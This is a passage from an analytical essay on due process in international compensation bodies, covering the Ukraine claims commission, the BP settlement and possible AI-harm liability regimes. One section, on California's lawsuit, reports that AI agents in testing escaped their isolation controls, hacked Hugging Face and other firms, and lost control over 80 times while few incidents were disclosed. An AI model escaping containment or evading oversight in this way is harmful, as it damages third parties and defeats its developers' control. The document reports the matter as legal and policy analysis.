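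Applicants still have fewer procedural rights than a party in court. The Ombudsperson can describe the case against them but cannot hand over secret evidence, and governments may refuse to share it even with the Ombudsperson. The full report goes to the committee but is not made public. The Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati left the office in 2021 after complaining that it lacked institutional independence. Only one sanctions list is covered by the full review. In July 2024 the Council gave the Focal Point, which handles the other lists, a larger role in gathering information but not the Ombudsperson's power over the result.

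This reform is the clearest case here of outside criticism changing the Security Council's procedures, but the criticism concerned asset freezes. Resolution 1904 does not mention the UN Compensation Commission, and the sequence of events suggests that the reform came from the European judgments and governments' fear of more of them. A listed person can now ask the Ombudsperson to examine their case, but a government under sanctions, or one that the Council orders to pay compensation, still has no equivalent.

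Part of the reason is probably that Kadi, unlike Iraq, had a court that could help him. His assets were in Europe, where judges could strike down the measure that froze them. Iraq's payments came out of oil revenue that the UN controlled in the 1990s, so no national government had to take a separate decision that its own courts could easily review. Critics had raised fairness in both cases for years, but the Council acted when an independent court made it hard not to.

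### BP and the formula it had signed

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed eleven workers and caused a huge oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. BP first paid victims through the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which Brilmayer describes as a $20 billion fund. In March 2012 the company agreed with lawyers for the claimants to settle most private claims for economic loss and property damage as a class action. Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans handling the lawsuits, approved the settlement that December. An administrator under his supervision decided the claims.

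BP had a strong reason to agree, because people who accepted the settlement gave up their right to sue. This let the company replace a vast number of possible trials with one set of rules. BP expected the settlement to cost about $7.8 billion, though most of it had no upper limit.

Under the rules, the administrator assessed business claims by formula, without investigating what had caused each loss. The administrator compared a firm's earnings in a period after the spill with its earnings in the same months of earlier years. Firms closest to the coast, and many in tourism and fishing, did not have to prove that the spill had caused their losses. Others had to show a certain pattern in their revenue. In the zone farthest from the Gulf, for example, a firm had to show that its revenue fell by at least 15 per cent over three months in 2010 and recovered by at least 10 per cent in 2011. A firm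 that met the test received compensation for the whole calculated loss.

BP could appeal any award of more than $25,000. It saw the file, and each side proposed a figure. The appeal panel had to choose one of the two, which discouraged both sides from proposing extreme figures. The loser could ask Judge Barbier to review the decision, although he could decline. From there, the loser could go to the federal court of appeals. The Governing Council's reforms of 2000 had also given Iraq more rights in larger claims, but the lowest threshold they set by amount was $100 million.

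Within months BP complained that it was paying for losses that did not exist or had nothing to do with oil. These were separate arguments with different outcomes.

The argument about losses that did not exist was about accounting. Many small firms record income when the money arrives and costs when they pay them. Suppose a builder did equally profitable work every year, but a customer who usually paid in the autumn paid for the 2010 work in January 2011. The builder's records would show much lower income in the autumn after the spill, even though there was no real loss. In October 2013 the federal appeals court told Barbier to reconsider, and in December he ruled that the administrator had to match income with the costs of earning it. BP was right about this, and without an appeal it would have gone on paying for such errors.

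BP also wanted claimants to prove that the spill had caused their losses, citing examples such as a mobile-phone shop that had burned down. Barbier refused, and in March 2014 the appeals court agreed with him. BP had accepted a formula that replaced individual proof, and one of its lawyers had confirmed in 2012 that a firm that satisfied it would be paid even if something else might have caused its loss. In December 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear BP's challenge.

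The result was sometimes hard on BP, but it was fair in a way that the fixed payments against Iraq were not. Both schemes presumed that the respondent had caused certain losses, but BP had negotiated the presumption with expert lawyers, and in return most of the litigation ended. Iraq had no part in writing the rules that presumed it was responsible for every departure from Kuwait.

The appeals delayed payment considerably. The courts stopped most business-loss payments from October 2013 until late May 2014, while they settled the two arguments and the administrator rewrote his accounting policy. Other kinds of claims continued. The dispute over accounts also continued. In 2017 the appeals court struck down part of the new policy, and the administrator had to recalculate some claims. In January 2018 BP set aside a further $1.7 billion for the remaining claims. Despite BP's rights of appeal,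 the settlement eventually cost it well over $10 billion, much more than it had originally estimated.

Most of this delay came from challenges to the rules, which held up thousands of firms at once, whereas an appeal against one award delayed only that claimant. A compensation body could reduce the harm by hearing disputes about its formula before it starts to pay, if the respondent already has the information to raise them. Some disputes would still come later. BP, for example, discovered the problem with the accounts only after awards began to arrive.

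No known document links BP's settlement to criticism of the UN Compensation Commission. American class-action law requires a judge to decide whether a settlement is fair, and BP negotiated its appeal rights with the claimants' lawyers.

### The four arrangements compared

The table describes the position of the party that paid or, for the sanctions list, the person who lost access to assets.

| | UN Compensation Commission | Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission | Ombudsperson for the sanctions list | BP settlement |
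|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Iraq | Each state, for its own violations | Listed people and organisations | BP |
| Notice | Quarterly summaries; full files in some large claims | Every claim in full | Summary of reasons, then the case to be answered | Rules that BP had negotiated; each award it could appeal |
| Evidence | Little in most claims; much more in the later environmental ones | Everything the other state submitted, and experts' reports | No secret evidence | The claim file on appeal |
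| Hearing | Rare, except in the environmental claims | Oral hearings on liability and again on damages | Talks with the Ombudsperson, but no hearing before the committee | Mostly written appeals; oral argument in court on the main disputes |
| Appeal | None | None; corrections and interpretations only | The process is itself a review, with no appeal to a court at the UN | Awards above $25,000, with possible court review |
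| Publication | Panel reports and decisions public; evidence and summaries closed | Awards public; hearings closed | Reports to the committee closed | Settlement and court rulings public; claim files closed |
| Duration | 14 years to decide 2.7 million claims; payments until 2022 | Almost nine years from agreement to final awards; no payment | Usually about a year for an application | Opened in 2012; business-loss payments stopped for about seven months, and some disputes lasted beyond 2017 |

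## The claims commission for Ukraine and an absent Russia

The International Claims Commission for Ukraine is the newest test of these questions. It is to decide claims for damage from Russia's full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022. *Designed for Justice, Dependent on Politics* (2026), a post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes it as the most significant new institution for international claims since the UN Compensation Commission. Its founding treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. Russia is expected to pay the awards but has not joined the convention.

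The treaty needs 25 ratifications and is not yet in force. Ten states and the European Union, out of 41 signatories, had ratified it by 6 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. The EU counts towards the 25, so 14 more ratifications were needed. Ukraine's ambassador to the Council of Europe had just said that about ten more countries planned to ratify soon, which would still have left the total four or five short (ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026)). Germany's parliament has since approved the treaty (Ukrinform's *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* (2026)). If the twenty-fifth ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, provided the ratifying parties also met a minimum share of the budget.

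### From a record of damage to a payment

The process began in the UN General Assembly, which, unlike the Security Council, cannot bind states. In November 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution ES-11/5, which recognised that Russia must make reparation and recommended a register of damage. In May 2023 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that had expelled Russia the year before, created the Register of Damage for Ukraine. Individuals, companies and the Ukrainian state submit claims and evidence to the Register, which records the claims that meet its criteria but does not decide whether anyone should receive money.

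By 30 April 2026 the Register had received almost 150,000 claims and recorded more than 45,000 of them, according to Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine* (2026). By June it had received more than 165,000, about 6 per cent of the UN Compensation Commission's total. It opened the last of its 43 categories on 30 September, so people can now claim for losses ranging from a relative's death to environmental damage.

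The new commission will take over the Register and decide the claims. It can start only after its Assembly, made up of all member states, authorises the transfer and the appointment of panels. Each step requires a two-thirds majority that includes every member paying the highest rate of contributions, so one large contributor could delay the first decision for years. The drafters presumably gave these states a veto because the members will have to cover the running costs until Russia does, whereas Iraq paid for the UN Compensation Commission from the start.

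Payment is the third step, and the treaty does not settle how it will happen. Under Article 21, Russia is "expected" to fund the awards, and no other member has to. Article 22 allows the Assembly to consider how to pay claimants once money is available, possibly through a compensation fund. Keen (2025), in *Draft convention establishing an international claims commission for Ukraine*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, wanted a firmer commitment. He wrote that earlier claims commissions had a fund from the beginning, or at least clear prospects of money. But the commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia had no such fund or prospects, and neither state paid the awards. On this point it is the closer precedent for Ukraine's commission.

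One difference is that other governments hold a great deal of Russian money. The EU has frozen roughly €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. In December 2025 EU leaders considered using these assets to back a loan to Ukraine, but decided instead to borrow €90 billion on the EU's own credit. According to Just Security, the treaty deliberately omits a rule on frozen assets so that governments could agree on how to decide claims without first settling the harder dispute over how to use them. But an award alone gives claimants no money, and the Ukrainian ambassador warned that trust in the system would not grow until someone was paid.

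### What the convention gives Russia

Much of the new commission's design comes from the UN Compensation Commission. Panels of three commissioners recommend awards to a Council of nine to fifteen member states. Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention calls the new commission "an administrative body", the same description that defenders of the UN commission relied on. It also requires the new commission to assume that Russia is responsible for all damage caused by Russia's wrongful acts. The table compares Russia's position under the convention with Iraq's.

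| | Iraq at the UN Compensation Commission | Russia under the Ukraine convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding Security Council resolution, which Iraq accepted | Treaty that binds only its members |
| Liability | Settled for direct losses | Assumed for damage caused by Russia's wrongful acts |
| Notice of claims | Quarterly summaries; files in some large claims | No rule |
| Right to comment | Written views on the summaries; speeches at the Governing Council's opening meetings | None for a non-member; an observer may address the Assembly, and a member may address the Council |
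| Access to files | In some large claims, with clearer rules from 2000 | No rule |
| Choice of commissioners | UN Secretary-General nominated; Governing Council appointed | Members nominate or candidates apply; Assembly approves the list; Council appoints |
| Final decision | Governing Council, which could change the amount | Council, which can approve a recommendation or send it back; Assembly in exceptional cases |
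| Standard of proof | Higher for larger claims | Left to later rules |
| Reasons | Required from panels | Required from panels, and from the Council when it sends a recommendation back |
| Review | None after approval, except corrections | None after approval; possible internal review before it |
| Publication | Decisions and panel reports public; evidence and article 16 reports closed | Left to later rules |

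If Russia stays outside the commission, it has fewer rights than Iraq had even in the early 1990s. Nobody has to tell Russia about a claim or consider its comments. The Council must report to the Assembly twice a year on the claims it has considered, the amounts awarded and any significant legal or factual matters. These reports resemble article 16 reports, but they cover claims only after the Council has considered them, and nobody has to send them to Russia.

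Membership would give Russia the same right as Ukraine to attend Council meetings and present its position, without a vote. If either country won a seat on the Council, it would have to abstain when the Council appointed commissioners, approved awards or adopted the main rules on evidence and valuation. It could still vote on some other rules, including those for resolving disputed issues. The terms are the same for both countries, but of the two, only Ukraine has ratified the treaty, so for now only Ukraine could use these rights.

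Under Article 28, Russia would have to accept responsibility for its aggression and other violations, agree to pay the awards and reimburse the other members' costs before it could join. It could then leave only after ten years or when the treaty ended, while other members need to give twelve months' notice. Magliveras (2025), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, also criticises the clause that leaves disputes between members to negotiation. In his view, it should have provided for a court or binding arbitration, especially in case Russia joined.

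Magliveras also sees a contradiction, because the treaty is open mainly to states that voted for the 2022 resolution, and Russia voted against it. Article 31 of the signed text resolves this by letting Russia accede at any time. More seriously, Russia would have to decide whether to join without knowing what part it could play. The Council would draft rules on Russia's participation only once Russia expressed an interest, and the Assembly would have to approve them by consensus. Any member, including Ukraine, could therefore block a rule that gave Russia access to files.

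Russia could ask to become an observer without accepting any responsibility. Observers may make oral and written statements to the Assembly, much as Iraq could address the Governing Council at its opening meetings. Like Iraq's speeches, these statements would not go to the commissioners who examine the claims. The Assembly could also refuse the request or attach conditions to it.

The convention improves on the older rules for deciding claims. The Governing Council could change an award itself, but the new Council can only send a recommendation back, with reasons, on grounds that the rules must define. In exceptional cases, it may refer the recommendation to a review panel of three panel chairs. If the Council still disagrees, the Assembly decides. Governments can still make the final decision, but only after several recorded steps.

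The rules on who may be a commissioner are less reassuring. Keen would have excluded Ukrainian and Russian nationals, and he points out that neither Eritrea nor Ethiopia could appoint its own nationals as arbitrators. Under the convention, however, nationality alone cannot disqualify a candidate. Russians could apply, but only members can nominate candidates, so Ukraine could put forward commissioners and Russia could not. Commissioners must be independent and have no personal or financial interest in a claim, but a Ukrainian commissioner deciding what Russia owes Ukrainians would still give Russia an easy reason to reject the result.

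### The rules still to come

Article 20 provides for fairness, transparency and "appropriate procedural safeguards", but does not list the safeguards. The Council will write the rules on evidence, valuation, disputed issues and publication, and the Assembly will approve them. Neither body will exist until the treaty is in force.

The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2026)2 on the creation of the Preparatory Committee* (2026) asks a preparatory committee of the signatories to draft the Assembly's rules of procedure, the rules for electing the executive director and the financial committee, a first budget and a scale of contributions. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not mention rules on claims or evidence. The Council of Europe's *International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026) reports that the committee, at its first meeting in June 2026, elected its chair, adopted its own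 rules and programme of work, and began discussing drafts for the commission's administrative bodies. The committee meets in private unless it decides otherwise, much as the Governing Council did when it wrote the rules for Iraq.

The later rules could considerably change how much Russia owes. If a Ukrainian air-defence missile misses a drone and destroys a flat, the new Council could hold Russia liable, because the convention counts the aggression itself as a wrongful act. The UN Compensation Commission held Iraq liable for damage from military operations by either side. But the convention covers damage "caused by" wrongful acts without defining how close the connection must be, so it is also unclear whether a factory could claim for foreign customers it lost because of the war. The arbitrators for Eritrea and Ethiopia refused to make Eritrea pay for everything that followed from its decision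 to start a war, and Russia's lawyers would presumably ask for the same limit.

People are filing claims before anyone has set the standard of proof. The Register's criteria help organise the evidence, but a claimant whose claim it records may still receive nothing. The delay also has an advantage for Russia, because the Council could still ask for Russia's views on the rules before adopting them, whereas the improved rules of 2000 came too late for most of the claims against Iraq.

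### An invitation that Russia rejects

The Security Council's decision bound Iraq, which spent years asking for files, lawyers and hearings. Russia rejects the whole process for Ukraine. The Ukraine convention does not bind it, and it can veto any Security Council resolution that would. Before the General Assembly voted in 2022, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the resolution's provisions "legally null and void". He also objected that a group of states would run the mechanism without the UN. Russian officials have repeatedly described any use of the frozen assets as theft, and in December 2025 the Russian central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court.

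A respondent that turns down a hearing has a weaker complaint than one that asks for a hearing and is refused. International courts accept this distinction. Under Article 53 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice can decide a case when one side stays away, though it must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. Without such a rule, a state could avoid a judgment by not appearing. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, although the United States had withdrawn from the case.

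This argument helps the Ukraine commission less than it might seem, because Russia has never consented to the commission. The court could judge the United States because the Americans had accepted its jurisdiction years earlier. In a 1954 dispute over gold taken from Rome during the Second World War, the court refused to rule on a claim that depended on whether Albania had broken international law, because Albania had not consented.

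Defenders can reply that the commission is not a court and will only measure a debt that already exists. Just Security traces the assumption of Russian responsibility to the general law of state responsibility, under which a state must repair the injury its wrongful acts cause. The European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Russia in July 2025, in a case that covered the first months of the full-scale invasion. This is a good reason not to reopen whether Russia broke the law but, as with Iraq, it does not establish how much any particular claimant lost.

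Another problem is that the invitation in Article 28 requires Russia to admit liability and promise to pay. The International Court of Justice hears states without requiring either. Iraq had also accepted liability, but it did not have to sign anything more before commenting on an article 16 report. Article 28 therefore looks more like terms of surrender than an invitation to a hearing. Keen, who supports the convention, thinks Russia could meet these terms only if it lost the war and a peace settlement required reparations.

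Russia can also object that its opponents built the commission. According to a document from the Austrian Parliament, the organisers of the drafting meetings in 2024 and early 2025 invited the 94 states that had voted for the 2022 resolution. Those states are slightly less than half of the UN's members; Magliveras notes that 14 states voted against and 73 abstained. The Assembly will fill the Council's seats with states that want one, in the order they joined the commission, which is likely to favour Ukraine's keenest supporters. The first three states to ratify were Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine.

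Keen's main concern is similar. Governments created the new commission before the fighting had stopped, without a binding Security Council resolution or an agreement between Russia and Ukraine like the one between Eritrea and Ethiopia. He presents this mainly as a threat to the commission's effectiveness, but it also makes the commission's neutrality harder to defend.

A claims body is not unfair merely because the respondent's opponents set it up. If it were, Russia's victims would have no forum at all, because Russia can veto a commission in the Security Council and refuse to create one by agreement. Several members of the UN Compensation Commission's Governing Council had fought Iraq, yet the environmental panel gave Iraq a fairly good hearing. The commissioners' conduct matters more than which states founded the commission. However, because so many of Ukraine's supporters are in charge,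 the Ukraine commission needs stronger protections for Russia than a neutral body would, and at present it has fewer than the UN Compensation Commission had.

Writers on the convention have focused more on whether anyone will pay than on due process. Völkerrechtsblog points out that there is no way to enforce the awards without Russia's cooperation, and Magliveras thinks it almost impossible to make a state pay when it denies wrongdoing. The two problems are connected, because if the money comes from frozen assets, Russia will almost certainly challenge the procedure that produced the awards.

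### How to hear a state that stays away

The South China Sea arbitration offers a useful model for dealing with an absent state. The Philippines brought the case in 2013, and China refused to take part. The arbitrators still sent China the filings and invited it to comment at each stage. They treated a position paper China had published as an objection to their jurisdiction, and they appointed their own experts on technical questions. China rejected the award in 2016, but it could not say that the arbitrators had hidden the case from it or ignored its known arguments.

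The Ukraine commission could adopt most of these methods under its later rules, without changing the convention. It could send Russia the proposed standards for each category, a list of the largest claims and a deadline for replying. It could also pay independent lawyers and engineers to argue against the largest claims. The $5 million that Iraq received to defend against the environmental claims gives a rough idea of the cost. Without Russia as a client, they could not supply documents from Moscow, but they could question an inflated valuation or a doubtful assumption, as Iraq's experts did with the model of Kuwait's burned oil.

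Sending Russia every file would be dangerous while the war continues. Some claimants have reported torture or sexual violence, and others may have family in occupied territory. A detailed claim for a damaged power station could show the Russian military what its missiles had hit and how long the repairs would take. The UN Compensation Commission did not face this problem on the same scale, because it opened after the fighting over Kuwait had ended.

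These risks justify withholding names, addresses and details of infrastructure, perhaps until some time after a ceasefire, but not the rules of valuation, the total for each category or the reasoning behind the awards. The commission could also decide the claims for deaths and destroyed homes first and leave the largest state and corporate claims until it is safer to share the evidence.

### What a court might ask before releasing Russian assets

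Under Article 21 of the Council of Europe convention, a court in a member state can enforce an award only if that state's law expressly permits it, so an award alone would not let a Ukrainian collect from Euroclear through a court in Brussels. A parliament would probably have to pass a law first, and Russia or its central bank could then challenge the law or the transfer.

The largest obstacle would be state immunity, which generally protects a foreign central bank's property from seizure. A fair claims procedure cannot remove it. Supporters of a transfer argue that it would be a lawful countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act intended to make another state meet its obligations. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly takes this view, according to Keen. Lawyers disagree about whether states other than the victim may take such measures, and whether spending the money would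 break the rule that countermeasures should be reversible where possible.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. The total of the awards would be an obvious measure of Ukraine's injury, so the commission's procedure could matter a great deal to a court. The total would be good evidence if the panels had tested the claims carefully, but a judge would have reason to trust it less if they had heard only from Ukraine.

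Courts already have tests for decisions made in a party's absence. Under the 1958 New York Convention, a court may refuse to enforce an arbitral award if the losing side had no proper notice or could not present its case. The convention would not apply directly, because the Ukraine commission is not an arbitral tribunal, but a judge might well ask the same questions. Because the test is whether a party had the opportunity to answer, a dated notice to Russia with enough time to reply would be valuable even if Russia did not respond.

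EU law gives Russia some further arguments. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions that affected it. Two years later, a lower EU court decided that Venezuela had no right to a hearing before the EU adopted general trade restrictions. Taking Russia's money to pay particular awards would be a much more specific measure, so Russia could argue that its case was closer to that of Kadi, the Saudi businessman who won because he had been unable to answer the evidence against him. But Kadi was an individual with fundamental rights, and EU judges might not give a state the same protection.

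The convention should at least leave records for a court to examine. If the members dissolve the commission, they must preserve its claims, evidence and decisions, whereas the UN Compensation Commission disposed of nearly all its claim files. But the convention has no rule like the one that let the UN Compensation Commission correct mistakes after approving an award. The Council should add one, because a court would hesitate to release money for an award known to be a duplicate.

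A peace settlement could make such a lawsuit unnecessary. Article 28 would allow Russia to pay "some other amount agreed to by Ukraine" instead of the full awards, which leaves room for the kind of negotiated lump sum that Graefrath wanted for Iraq. The two governments could use the commission's findings to negotiate the total, and Ukraine could then use them to divide the money among claimants. As with earlier lump sums, an inflated claim would not increase what Russia owed, so Russia would have much less need to see each file.

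## What AI developers and their host states would be owed

No international body exists to compensate people for harm from AI. The proposals that researchers and campaigners published in 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with who should pay, and mostly leave open what the payer could see, contest or appeal.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, surveys schemes that already pay for harm across borders, including those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, victims claim only against the reactor's operator, whoever else contributed to the accident. Lawyers call this "channelling". Victims do not have to prove fault, a rule known as strict liability. Claims are covered first by at least €700 million of private insurance, then by at least €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. Tran expects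 an AI regime to need some mix of channelling, pooled funds, risk-sharing between states and strict liability, but deliberately proposes no particular institution, and so no rules on hearings or appeals. In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran also argues for no-fault schemes in connection with regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025) proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading firms would cover the rest, in proportion to how risky their own work was. In Lawfare, he presents this as a remedy for safety rules that go out of date as the technology changes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined disaster occurs.

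The most detailed legal text is a model bill for American states, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable if an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. The bill creates no fund or claims body. Victims would sue in the ordinary courts, alone or as a class, so the developer would have the same rights to a hearing and an appeal as any other defendant.

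None of these proposals sets out what kind of hearing the payer would need, but some of it can be inferred. Investors in a catastrophe bond would mainly want a say on whether the defined disaster had happened. Under Friedman's plan, a bankrupt developer would have little reason to argue over whether it caused $20 billion of damage or $30 billion, because it could not pay either sum. Its rivals would pay the difference, so they would need their own right to contest the total, even though they had no part in the accident.

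### How AI claims would differ from the claims against Iraq

Iraq had clearly invaded Kuwait, but several companies may have contributed to an AI accident. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, it is fairly clear that the local firm is responsible, but not whether the American company is too.

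The Future of Life Institute's bill would make every frontier developer in the chain liable for the whole loss. Victims could collect from one developer, which could then recover a share from the others. A compensation body could sensibly use the same order, because disputes between the companies over shares would not delay payment to victims. However, strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. If a hospital's computers fail, someone still has to show that an AI agent caused the failure, and whose agent it was.

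A host state's responsibility would be a separate issue from the developer's. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state can be responsible for threats to life abroad that come from AI development on its territory. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applied this principle to environmental damage. On this argument, the state is responsible for failing to deal with the threat. A ruling against a developer would not prove that failure, so the state would need its own hearing on what it knew and what it could reasonably have done.

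The Commission kept claimants' files from Iraq, whereas an AI developer would hold much of the evidence that claimants need, such as logs, test results and internal warnings. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI labs' lack of transparency makes liability hard to establish, and they propose duties to document safety work. A claims body would therefore need the power to demand records and penalise developers that withhold them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, has such a penalty. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

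Companies also have rights that Iraq did not have. The European Convention on Human Rights protects a company's possessions and its right to a fair hearing. The due-process clauses of the US Constitution protect companies, but a federal appeals court held in a 2002 case against Libya that they do not protect foreign states. A developer might therefore have a stronger claim to a hearing in an American court than a foreign government, although the government could rely on state immunity.

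These rights do not require a full trial before every decision. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine that an Italian regulator had imposed on a company, because the company could have the whole decision reviewed in court. But in 2016 it ruled against Switzerland, which had applied UN sanctions connected with Saddam Hussein's government by freezing the assets of an Iraqi businessman and a Panamanian company he managed. It held that the Swiss courts had violated their right to a hearing by refusing to examine whether they belonged on the sanctions list. A Security Council resolution would not necessarily protect an AI compensation body from the same objection.

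The Security Council is unlikely to create an AI compensation body, because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto it. A treaty would bind only the states that joined, so due process would be part of the bargaining. Brilmayer's point about Eritrea and Ethiopia gives some reason for hope, because an American model could harm people in China and a Chinese model could harm Americans, so each government could end up on either side. A country that has many AI users but no major developer would not have the same incentive to protect the payer.

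### California's suit against OpenAI

Developers and governments can disagree about responsibility even when they agree on much of what happened, as a current lawsuit shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for its experiments and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

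OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

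That reply could matter if a court were deciding whether OpenAI had been careless. If no laboratory knew how to contain such agents reliably, OpenAI could argue that it had done as well as anyone could. California could answer that, in that case, a careful company would not have run the test. The reply would be no defence under a strict-liability rule like the one in the Future of Life Institute's bill, but the reported damage at Hugging Face was far too small for that bill to apply.

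The two sides also disagree about evidence. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. These are allegations, but they show how much an outside investigator depends on the developer. In August, 15 other attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)).

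California is suing mainly to stop and punish the conduct. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of its unfair-competition law. A company that paid to repair its systems would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost.

The penalty could depend heavily on how the court counts violations, so a respondent may care more about the counting rule than about any single incident. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, two defendants would owe $400,000. If it found that misleading statements had deceived a million users and counted each user as a violation, they would owe $5 billion. These figures are illustrations, not California's demand.

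### How the EU would fine a developer

The European Union already has a procedure for fining AI developers large sums. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could therefore be fined up to $3 billion.

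The detailed rules are in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. A case would run as follows:

1. The European Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings.
2. The provider can ask for the file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed.
3. A limited number of the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the documents on the file without redactions. They may not show them to the provider.
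4. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can ask for more time.
5. The European Commission decides. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If the European Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, the provider can also object that the expert is not independent or suitably qualified. However, the provider's access to the file does not cover the internal documents of the regulator or its scientific panel.

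CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of a technology trade association, objected in April to draft rules that allowed as little as 14 days for a reply. It asked for at least four weeks, and two months in complex cases. The final rules gave 21 days and kept the page limit. CCIA Europe also wanted the European Commission to drop its power to order urgent measures before opening a case, or at least to hear the provider first. The Commission kept the power, which lets it hold a model off the market if there appears to be a violation and a risk of serious damage. The article granting this power does not give providers a right to be heard first.

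The regulation provides for a written reply but no oral hearing, which is little more than Iraq had in most claims. The important differences are that a developer knows the accusation, can have its own experts examine the evidence, and can take the result to an independent court. The shortest deadline for a reply is three weeks, much less than the 180 days that the secretariat's 1992 draft would have allowed Iraq for large claims. But access to the file is worth more than the extra time, since Iraq would have had only a summary to answer.

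The access rules for outside experts could be especially useful to a compensation body. Claimants may need to protect medical records or business secrets, and a developer may not want a rival to read its source code. Letting each side's outside experts see the other's evidence under a duty of secrecy would protect much of this information while still allowing the experts to test it.

A weakness of the procedure is that the European Commission both investigates and decides the case, so a provider's protection depends heavily on the court. *Recital 169* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, not only fines. Nobody has yet seen how well this works for AI developers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal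 investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

A fine also involves one company and one set of findings, and it does not compensate victims. The EU's procedure is therefore a reasonable model for deciding whether a developer is liable, but it offers no method for handling a million claimants.

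### Who has to accept the result

Designers of a compensation body would have to persuade several groups with different aims. Host states decide whether to join a treaty or enforce its awards at home. Claimants decide whether to apply and whether to give up the right to sue. A developer's consent matters less if the money is already in a fund, but a great deal if someone has to collect from the developer after each award. A court may then ask whether the developer knew the claim and had a chance to answer. Courts might ask the same about claims against Russia if Russia does not take part.

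In psychology experiments in the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared procedures in which the parties presented their own cases with procedures in which an investigator did it for them. Participants tended to think the first kind fairer, even when they lost. This weakens the case for the Commission's inquisitorial procedure, although students in mock trials have much less at stake than refugees waiting for compensation.

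Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found in 1990 that people can find a procedure fairer when they have a say, even if it cannot change the decision. Students in their experiment received work targets. Those who could give their views before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke only afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The result partly supports the idea that people value respect as well as influence. The danger is that an institution could use a pointless hearing to make an unfair decision look better.

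Robert Folger found in 1977 that in some conditions, people who had voiced their opinion about unfair pay felt worse than people who had not, perhaps because they had expected their views to count. A developer that spent months answering a claim could react the same way if none of its arguments appeared in the decision. This is a practical reason to require the decision-makers to answer its main points.

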